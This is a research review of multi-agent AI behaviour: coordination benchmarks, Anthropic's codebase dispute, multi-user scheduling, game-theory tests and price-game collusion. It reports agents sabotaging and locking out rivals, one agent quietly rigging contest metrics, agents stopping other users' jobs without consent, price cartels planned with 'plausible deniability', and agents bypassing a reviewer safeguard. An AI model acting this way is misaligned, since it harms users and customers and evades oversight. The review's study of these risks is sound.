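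The pairs may also have passed without dividing the work as intended. Only 13% of the GPT-5.5 pairs produced changes that merged cleanly, yet 51% passed, so in most passing pairs the two agents' changes either conflicted or were identical. When changes conflict, the test applies only the first agent's code, so the pair can pass only if that code already contains both features. In 32% of pairs, the agents copied from each other until their code was identical. The CooperBench team describes this as a failure that tends to lose one of the features.

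The extra structure for GPT-5.5 made one agent the lead, responsible for combining the code, and gave the pair a task list and a shared scratchpad. The scratchpad mattered most. Without it, passes fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46, whereas removing the written rules of procedure did no harm. The structured pair took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds and one agent took 3 minutes 50 seconds, so adding the second agent raised reliability by about five points but did not save time.

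The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organising teams of agents. In that paper, two equal agents under CooperBench's standard set-up still achieved only half of what one agent could do, and organising the same two agents differently recovered the whole loss. *Relic* also excludes 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. GPT-5.5's equal pairs pass 59% of the rest, so the published scores had made agents look worse at teamwork than they were.

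Adding agents makes the work harder. On 46 of the original tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. If each new agent brings another feature that has to pass, success would fall somewhat even with perfect coordination. Assuming that features pass independently, a 68.6% success rate with two features means each passes about 83% of the time, so four would all pass 47% of the time. On that assumption, slightly more than half of the fall comes from the extra work and the rest from worse coordination. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of robots, success fell less, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

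### Bigger teams and longer jobs

Anthropic ran swarms of agents that built games, and the results differed between generations of its models. With 80 agents, swarms of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The agents also merged a much smaller share of their proposals in swarms of 80 than in swarms of 10.

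Newer models merged most of what they proposed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so while keeping largely to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 did so while working on files that other agents had written. Sonnet 5 was the newest model in the comparison but belongs to a cheaper line than Mythos Preview, so the improvement seems to depend more on how recently Anthropic trained a model than on how capable it is.

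Anthropic also tried assigning roles to the agents and making one of them chief executive, but neither made much difference. A lead did help in the CooperBench runs, perhaps because it had to combine the code and had a shared list to work from, whereas a title in a prompt gives an agent no new way to see what the others have done.

*TeamBench* (2026) suggests that a team with fixed roles mostly helps models that do poorly alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher in a team than alone, while the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 37.8% in a team and 35.6% alone. Part of this pattern may be luck, since a model that did badly by chance when working alone would appear to gain from a team. Still, a strong model that can do most of a task alone has less to gain from a team and just as many chances for something to go wrong.

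Some jobs do need a group. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts 3 to 20 agents with different skills in a role-playing game, where miners might have to supply a smelter who supplies the smiths. The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks. One agent given all the roles and items completed 28.6%, and a team that couldn't talk completed 22.9%. Giving the silent team a plan written by a person lowered its score to 17.6%, because agents stuck to their part of the plan after it had stopped working and couldn't revise it together.

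GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini 3 Flash but completed fewer tasks, so more communication did not guarantee success. Shu and colleagues also report that less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to the result, but they count every action in a failed task as useless. In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed, about 61% of actions contributed. They tested small or inexpensive models, so their results can't show how the strongest models would do.

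### Facts that only one agent holds

More capable models show the clearest gain on problems that psychologists call hidden profiles. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows a different one. Each agent therefore sees three reasons to hire A and one to hire B, although the group as a whole knows three reasons to hire A and four to hire B. The group chooses correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it into account.

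Anthropic gave such choices to groups of four Claude agents, 400 times for each model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time. Those groups fell below the 50% expected by chance because the facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong answer, and discussion tended to confirm it. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups could reason well enough but failed to pool what they knew.

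With 400 decisions per model, chance can't account for a gap that large. Mythos 5 also did well in a separate experiment, in which an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that trusted every report would have done well with hidden profiles but badly with the lying scout, so Mythos 5 probably succeeded by judging the evidence better. Even so, its groups got wrong about one in seven decisions that a single informed agent would have got right.

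### Copies that make the same choice

Some shared tasks require agents to do different things, which is harder when the agents are alike. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to one another first. In several runs of a writing workshop, agents given no guidance on subject called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

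The same habit that produces harmless duplicate stories can use up a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Asking more often makes sense for an agent whose job is waiting, but when every agent does it, the queue fills with requests.

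Better reasoning alone can't solve this kind of problem. Suppose ten identical copies of a model must cover ten jobs without communicating. If each works out which job is most important and takes it, all ten take the same job. However intelligent they are, the best they can do is choose at random, which covers about 65% of the jobs on average, since the chance that nobody picks a given job is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But if the designer numbers the copies, each can take the job with its own number, and together they will cover all ten.

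*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports this type of loss in an experiment where all the information was correct. Agents that received the same input responded with the same probabilities, so a group choosing independently could at best match a well-tuned random choice. When the agents strongly favoured one option, the group did much worse than this limit and left capacity unused.

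It is less certain whether more capable models make the problem worse. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round, without communicating, whether to request one unit of a scarce resource. With four agents and two units, requests exceeded supply in 72.5% of rounds for larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4, and in 53.8% for smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. If each agent had decided by a coin toss, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

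The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points, so the agents shared a resource but not a goal. An agent scored a point by requesting a unit when at most two agents did, or by holding back when more than two requested one. Otherwise it lost a point. Under these rules, a high overload rate does not prove that the agents reasoned badly. Three agents that always request and one that always holds back are in equilibrium, even though they overload the system in every round. If one of the three stopped requesting, it would still lose a point, although the other two would get their units.

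Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts. In groups of three with one unit to share, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%, so an uneven mix of personalities could produce the whole difference between large and small models. Two of the paper's results for four-agent runs with large models are also hard to reconcile. The paper places 19 of the 20 agents from these runs in a category whose members joined an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, with at least three of the four agents requesting each time, the average agent must have joined in at least 54%.

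In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) cites that comparison as support for a broader theory. His own experiment used seven agents running very small models, the largest with 410 million parameters. He made the groups more sophisticated by mixing models and letting agents adapt, which is different from using more capable models. These changes usually increased overload when the available units could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and reduced it when they could serve more. This result is useful for allocating charging points among electric cars, but it doesn't show that intelligence causes the overload.

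### Which failures newer models reduce

Failures of skill are decreasing. Anthropic's newer models are better at merging and pooling facts. Chirra and colleagues had agents write programs to play cooperative games, and the programs from weaker models scored lower both in self-play and with partners from separate runs. In the card game Hanabi, the best programs averaged 21.9 points with copies of themselves, compared with 17.5 for the best earlier method based on language models. Failures of skill are probably decreasing in shared code too, though an unknown part of that decrease is due to better tools.

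Agents' tendency to make identical choices shows no comparable decline. The remedy is mostly to design the group differently, by giving agents separate jobs, a channel for agreeing on who does what, or some randomness. But agents can also use a channel to collude, as they did when they fixed prices in Anthropic's pricing game. A shared list of jobs won't help when principals have given their agents incompatible instructions, as in Anthropic's codebase dispute.

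The evidence on willingness to help is the most dated. Every model in Yadav and colleagues' exchange is at least a year old. o3 treated information as something to trade, but its successors may no longer do so, or their notes may show it less clearly. Rerunning the exchange with current models would be inexpensive, and it would be more informative with enough models to narrow that confidence interval. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.16 would have an interval of about −0.21 to 0.49, which is narrow enough to rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

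## Conflict among agents with different goals

Agents that share a goal can fix many of their failures by pooling facts or dividing the work. When agents serve different people, pooling facts may only reveal that those people want incompatible things. The agents then have to compromise, consult the people they serve, or fight. Anthropic's codebase dispute experiment tested which of these agents choose when their instructions directly contradict each other.

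### Three agents, one backend

Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, and told each copy to move it from Python to a different programming language. The copies had enough control over the server to override one another, and at first none knew about the others. Each dispute could last up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 disputes per model.

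All the models fought. The agents quickly concluded that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the rivals' work while protecting their own. Their methods became more aggressive as the dispute went on. They cut off rivals' access to the server, disguised their own software as something a rival would leave alone, and wrote programs that kept shutting down a rival's processes.

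Anthropic counted a dispute as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of disputes, while most disputes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still going when time ran out. Each model had 120 runs, so a difference this large can't be due to luck.

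Agents could agree to truces once they worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. In many of these runs, the agents apologised in shared files, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

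In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic therefore doubts that willingness to cooperate grows with other abilities, and warns that models that are better at carrying out plans can also use force sooner. The reversals are still good evidence that these agents were disposed to settle, since negotiating doesn't help an agent that has already won finish its task. But even a short lockout could do damage on a live system, and a benchmark that recorded only the ending would count the run as peaceful.

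A truce can also fail the agents' users. At most one of the three users could get the language they wanted, so the obvious course was to ask a human which one. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language's version performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents handed over the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions, even though the winner had helped choose the terms of the contest.

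Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in deployment, but it deliberately gave the agents conflicting instructions and gave each one the means to lock out the others, so the experiment doesn't show how often deployed agents fight. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all faced the same situation. But all the models came from Anthropic, and it isn't clear whether Mythos 5 makes peace because it understands more or because Anthropic trained it to.

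### One agent per user, or one for everybody

People's requests more often compete without contradicting each other, which leaves room for compromise. Paliskara and colleagues studied requests of this kind in 77 scenarios across four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each want a fix merged before a release, but the test system can't check all the fixes in time. In the third, a fully booked clinic can see an urgent patient only by moving somebody else's routine appointment. In the fourth, 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request, such as having only a side dish.

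The researchers compared a single agent that served all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another. The table gives the results for two Claude models in the first three settings.

| Setting and score | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
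| Merge queue: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as a team did. Teams did much worse with the token budget when they couldn't send messages, with Opus 5 falling to 7% and Sonnet 5 to 2%. At the clinic, removing messages made little difference or even helped. In directly comparable runs, silent teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time and talking teams 69.5%. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes, which may have contained most of the information they needed.

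Very little of this resembled the fight over the backend. With the token budget, the most common problem in large teams was that agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also wasted tokens on work they never finished. Suppose four jobs need 50 units each, are useful only when complete, and share a budget of 100. Two can finish if the other two wait, but if all four start and split the budget evenly, each gets 25 and none finishes.

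GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, presumably because the takeovers freed tokens for more valuable jobs. A benchmark that scored only the group's total would therefore tend to reward agents for takeovers. Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

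Opus 5's restraint may have kept some urgent patients at the clinic from getting timely appointments. When its teams failed an urgent patient, they had often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This happened in 75% of failures when each patient explained everything in one call. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a substitute, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care. Missing information explains only part of Opus 5's failures. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent on the team eventually had all of them in 80% of the failed cases.

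The group orders failed largely because agents acted before reading their messages. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but that agent had received the message before acting in only 47–67%. Agents that had received the request honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for agents that hadn't received it. In most runs, at least one agent also made an edit that went against the request, such as removing the item someone had asked for. Opus 5 rated more than half of the Claude teams' runs as including an unfounded claim about a person, but it was one of the two models under test, and nobody checked its ratings against human opinion.

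### How much of the loss is conflict

To fix the failures at the clinic, the researchers told every agent not to put off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both final rates are higher than the single agent's, although the single agent did not have these instructions. Such simple instructions would not have resolved a real conflict of interest, so poor procedure probably caused most of the loss at the clinic.

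The same is true of the group orders, where requiring agents to read their messages first fixed 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun. Letting only one lead agent check out fixed 47.4%, hardly more than the plain rerun.

Competing interests mattered more with the token budget and the merge queue, because someone had to decide whose work would go undone. Each agent initially knew only its own user's account of why a job was important, whereas the single agent could compare them all. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In the merge queue, agents reached 97% of the best possible value when they knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead began by dropping the last fix. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order of priority but no lead.

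These fixes depend on a ranking that the users accept. In the experiment, the researchers set the values behind the score, and users could not dispute their job's rank. Real users might also exaggerate the importance of their jobs if they knew an agent was ranking them. A manager can settle such disputes within a firm, but people booking a holiday together have no one with that authority.

Paliskara and colleagues are turning three of the settings into a public benchmark, MAMUBench, which has 74 scenarios and leaves out the three merge-queue scenarios. They warned at publication that the code might not be available yet. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so repeating each one 20 times, as the researchers usually did, would take about 68 billion. Few outside groups will be able to afford that, which makes cheaper tests attractive even if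 they leave out most of the interaction.

### Dilemmas on paper

The easiest way to test for conflict is to describe one and ask the model what to do. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,535 scenarios about matters such as autonomous weapons, election manipulation and medical trials. The scenarios are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involved several actors with a strategic choice, and matched each to an average of about three simple games. It then wrote a story for each match, told from both players' points of view, and graded the results for realism and fit with the game. The researchers kept about 85% of the stories. As a check, two members of the team sorted 30 of them by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26.

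Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the scenarios include Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The scenarios also include a pure coordination game, in which any match is equally good, and a small set without a conflict.

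Cobben and colleagues gave a model the story from each side separately and paired its two answers. A scenario counted as a success if the pair produced the highest total payoff. Across 15 models, 39% of scenarios failed this test. The table shows success rates for six of the models, including their rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the researchers showed only the payoffs, without the story.

| Model | All scenarios | Prisoner's Dilemma, story | Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs only | Stag Hunt, story |
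|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.09 | – | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its score. The tiny Llama 3.2 3B beat GPT-5.2, and the gap is too large and too stable across repeated runs to be chance. But Llama 3.2 3B did not understand the games. It correctly identified which game a scenario represented 11% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2. When given only the payoffs, it failed every scenario in which a single choice was best for both players. Its results across the games are what we would expect from a model that always picks the same one of the two labels.

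The stories probably gave the model the help it needed, because in many of them one option sounds responsible, such as enforcing safeguards or respecting patients' consent, and the other sounds shady. A model can choose the decent-sounding option without thinking about the other player. Opus 4.5's collapse from 0.98 to zero is therefore also less damning than it looks. The story about autonomous weapons mentions a frightened public and the danger of accidental war, which give a model reasons to show restraint whatever its rival does. Those reasons are missing when the game is presented only as two columns of numbers.

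Adding the payoffs to the otherwise unchanged story had a smaller effect. It lowered the success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average, though the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some other models hardly changed. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options in the coordination game, because two models could match by both picking the first one. Success fell by 10.5 points on average but by only 3–6 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, so the stronger models relied less on option order. In Battle of the Sexes, pairs matched 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random choices, because copies of the same model tend to choose their own side's favourite.

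### Interventions worth up to 31 points

Cobben and colleagues then tried adding a paragraph to each story that described a message, a contract, a penalty, a side payment or a mediator. The mediator helped most, raising the success rate of the six models tested from 0.62 to 0.93. But in the added text, a respected mediator has already privately recommended the action that leads to a good joint outcome, so a model that always took advice would do very well. The result shows that models follow a trusted recommendation, but not that they can find or agree on a good mediator. In *CoopEval*, agents had to propose a mediator themselves and vote.

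In Chicken, adding contracts raised crashes from 6% of scenarios to 38%, and adding messages raised them to 26%. The added text told each player that the other had signed a contract or promised to swerve. Going straight is the best reply to a player who will swerve, so many players went straight. Each reasoned correctly from false information, because the supposed contract bound nobody. A real contract would have made at least one of them swerve. These crashes show the risk of agents believing unverified promises, but they provide little evidence about enforceable contracts.

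### What a single written choice can show

A model's answer to one of these stories is evidence of what it would advise someone who described the dilemma in the same way. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models as advisers, not as agents acting for a user. Advice matters when ministers and executives ask for it, but it is weaker evidence about how an agent behaves in a dispute, because a model reading the story is told that there is another player, what that player wants, and which outcomes are possible. The agents in the codebase dispute had to discover all of this for themselves, and their first guess about the others' motives was wrong.

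The written test also gives the model no second player to respond to. Since neither side hears from the other, the researchers could calculate how mixed pairs of models would do by recombining existing answers. By that calculation, Opus 4.5's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma falls by about 44 points with other models as partners, mostly because the others defect. A real agent would see the defection and could protest, retaliate or leave. A large part of keeping the peace is retaliating only in proportion and stopping once the other side does.

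### Equal skill, unequal cooperation

Affonso's battery of 38 games does let models respond, since most games last ten rounds. It also separates competitive skill from cooperation more clearly. The models' competitiveness scores all lay between 0.28 and 0.38, even though their cooperation varied widely, as noted earlier. Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

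The four stronger Anthropic models fell within a narrow band, from 69.0% to 71.5%. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so it is hard to predict how cooperative a model will be just from knowing that one of those two companies made it. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between versions 2.0 and 3, while OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. A firm that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini could have ended up with a much less cooperative agent and seen no sign of this on a capability benchmark.

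Affonso also suggests that cooperation rises with ability within a generation, because Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time. The comparison is unsafe, because only the Haiku models also played against other language models, and the stronger models had just one trial of each pairing. Opus 4.6 returned cooperation 92.8% of the time and forgave 4.5% of defections, so against opponents that cooperated a fraction *x* of the time, its own rate would be roughly

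$$0.928x + 0.045(1-x),$$

which comes to 40% when *x* is about 0.4. Less friendly opponents could therefore have made Opus 4.6 look just like a Haiku model.

Several models appear in both this battery and *GT-HARMBENCH*, and the two give very different impressions of them. The second column below shows how often two copies of a model both cooperated in the written Prisoner's Dilemma, and the third shows how often the model cooperated in Affonso's games.

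| Model | Written dilemma, one choice | Neutral labels, repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 14–22% after the first round |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 56% |

The results can be reconciled. Affonso's prompts have no story, and the GPT and Llama models in the table also mostly stopped cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma of *GT-HARMBENCH* when they saw only the payoffs. The Gemini models seem to be more influenced by future rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated with Affonso's opponents until the last round, when it always defected, which is consistent with its defecting when there is only one round. Llama 3.3 70B differed from the other models by cooperating more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), which would give an opponent a reason to defect.

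Opus 4.5's behavior is harder to explain. It cooperated in 56% of final rounds, which Affonso takes as a sign that it may value cooperation for its own sake. Yet it defected in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that showed only the payoffs. Perhaps nine rounds with a cooperative opponent led it to keep cooperating, or perhaps it didn't account for the game ending.

### Whether abler agents make peace

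Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, but its copies were among the worst at settling the codebase dispute. Its way of reciprocating may explain both results. An agent that returns cooperation and punishes defection does well against a friendly opponent whose moves it can see clearly. But if it mistakes a colleague's ordinary work for an attack, it retaliates, which gives the colleague a real attack to punish. Two agents that each independently forgave only 4.5% of defections would take about 11 rounds on average before either cooperated. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody has tested whether a model's conduct in these games predicts its conduct over a codebase.

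If it is right, an agent's ability to work out why another agent is in its way matters most. Mythos 5's truces fit that idea and are the best support in these experiments for the prediction that better models will settle their disputes. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models also mostly settled within two hours, while dozens of disputes between the older models never ended. But the dispute was easy to talk through because an agent lost nothing by revealing its instructions. In the bargaining problem, a weak agent gained by pretending to be strong, so agents couldn't rely on what others said.

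The two sets of written games count against the simpler claim that ability alone makes a model choose cooperation. GPT-5.2 almost always recognised which game it was in and still failed most Stag Hunts. But these were one-shot games without communication or enforceable promises, where even someone who expects capable agents to cooperate would expect cooperation to be difficult. The results of Affonso's bargaining games are more encouraging. Two players each named the share they wanted, and both could end up with nothing if their combined demands were too high. Models typically demanded between 32% and 51%, which is usually low enough for the demands to be compatible, and models that cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand more.

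The work of Paliskara and colleagues is a more demanding test, because the models were recent and could communicate. Opus 5, the stronger model, did modestly better overall than Sonnet 5. Its teams achieved a larger share of what a single agent achieved with the token budget (47% against 38%) and the merge queue (88% against 84%), but a smaller share at the clinic (84% against 88%). Agents can avoid conflict and still serve their users badly. Opus 5 never took over another user's job without consent, but its teams still lost more than half the value that one agent would have delivered from the token budget.

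Anthropic's truces have the same weakness. The 98% figure counts a truce as a success whether the agents refer the matter to a human, which protects all three users, or settle it through a private contest, which protects only the winner's user. A firm choosing an agent for shared work would need to know how many truces ended with a person deciding.

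## Collusion and other harmful cooperation

In the codebase dispute, the Mythos 5 agents that held a private contest cooperated well, but two of their three users lost out. Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people without an agent in the group, such as customers, or help each other get around a rule that protects someone else. A higher cooperation score is therefore not always an improvement. Mukobi and colleagues left this problem unsolved in 2023, and it is now much less hypothetical.

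### Why teamwork and cartels need the same skills

An agent that shares a codebase with others has to predict what they will do, signal what it will do itself, and keep its word when breaking it would be easier. A seller in a price-fixing cartel needs the same skills to judge whether its rivals will hold their prices, convince them that it will hold its own, and resist undercutting them. Researchers call these skills dual-use because training that improves them makes an agent better at both legitimate cooperation and collusion.

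Suppose two vending machines stand side by side and sell the same bottled water, which costs each owner $1 a bottle. Of 100 passers-by, 50 would pay up to $4 for a bottle and 50 would pay up to $2. Competition keeps the price at $1.20, and everybody buys. Then the agents running the machines agree to charge $3, and the 50 people who would pay only up to $2 stop buying.

| | Price of $1.20 | Price of $3 |
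|---|---|---|
| Bottles sold | 100 | 50 |
| Profit of both sellers together | $20 | $100 |
| Buyers' gain (value of the water minus the price) | $180 | $50 |
| Total | $200 | $150 |

The sellers gain $80 and the buyers lose $130. The $50 difference is wasted, because 50 people go without water that was worth $2 to each of them and cost $1 to supply.

A benchmark that counted only the players' welfare would record the price agreement as a fivefold improvement. The geometric mean used in *Welfare Diplomacy* would also rise, from 10 to 50, because the buyers aren't players and their losses wouldn't be counted. A seller could earn $95 instead of $50 by quietly cutting its price to $2.90 and winning every customer, and most cooperation tests would give a high mark to an agent that kept to the agreement instead.

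### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. This is a standard economic model in which sellers of identical goods each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. In theory, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic ran the game without direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public board where they listed their goods.

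The price floors are clearly collusion, but the price matching is harder to interpret. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, though that price would be close to cost. Anthropic counts the matching as collusion but doesn't report the level at which prices settled.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that seller agents with no communication channel could drift into keeping prices high. Warnings in the prompt often failed if collusion was still profitable and nothing in the market penalised it, much as a written ban had failed in *Institutional AI*. In another of their simulations, agents competed for cheap computing time, and two agents could end up fast-tracking each other's jobs while delaying everyone else's. The same behaviour would look like healthy reciprocity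 in a two-player game.

Anthropic suspects that agents collude easily partly because they behave so similarly. But similarity can also break up cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which badly reduced their earnings. A cartel of copies of one model might therefore form quickly but also collapse in a single round. Sellers in real markets will use different models, so they may not collude as easily or defect all at once.

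### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena is a longer and messier test from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. Each agent manages its own vending machine at a shared location, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and can email its rivals. The prompt encourages ruthlessness by telling the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year.

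Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena in February 2026, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs also found deception and attempts to gain power over rivals in Opus 4.6 and in the two models that followed, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*. It left that training out of Opus 4.8, which did not repeat the misconduct that concerned Anthropic but fell for more scams, negotiated worse deals and made less money.

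Removing the training reduced collusion but did not end it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models had. Anderson therefore overstates the change slightly when he writes that the lying and the cartels disappeared with the training.

The loss of business skill is another case of the dual-use problem, since the same training seems to have helped the model both resist tricks and use them. The commentator argues that leaving a model naive can't be a lasting solution, and suspects that the lack of that training made Opus 4.8 easier to hijack through instructions hidden in the text it reads. Anthropic did find Opus 4.8 somewhat weaker than Opus 4.7 against such attacks, but the link to the missing training is the commentator's guess.

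Cartels increased again with Claude Fable 5 in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

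Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Volume doesn't explain the whole difference, because after Andon Labs adjusted for it, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It knew the rules, so a quiz on competition law would not have revealed the problem. Collusion did not win Fable 5 the Arena either, and it finished behind both its rivals. The Arena ranks agents by the money they make, so Andon Labs had to read what the agents wrote to look for cartels.

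TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar schemes to divide up products or set price floors. It then broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Each broken truce would lower a score for keeping promises, but some of them may have saved customers money, because an agent that reliably keeps its agreements does more damage in a cartel.

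### Favours that skip review

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents that got around a safeguard for each other even though, unlike members of a cartel, they had nothing to gain from it. They gave two agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent owned some of the files and could edit only those. If its task needed a change to the other agent's file, it was instructed to send the request to a reviewer, a program that approved only changes that would not harm other teams.

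After two practice tasks, the reviewer stopped responding for the remaining ten. The agent that needed the change was stuck, but the owner of the file could still make the edit. The researchers never told the owner to help or rewarded it for doing so. They also kept the roles fixed throughout each run, so the owner could not expect a favour in return.

A favour is an unreviewed edit that one agent, the owner, makes outside its own task and that the other agent's task needs. At least one favour occurred in 58.8% of runs in FavorBench, a benchmark built for the study, and in 95% of runs in an adapted version of CooperBench. In about half of FavorBench's favours, nobody had asked the owner for anything. The owner had seen a request addressed to the reviewer in the shared channel and acted on it.

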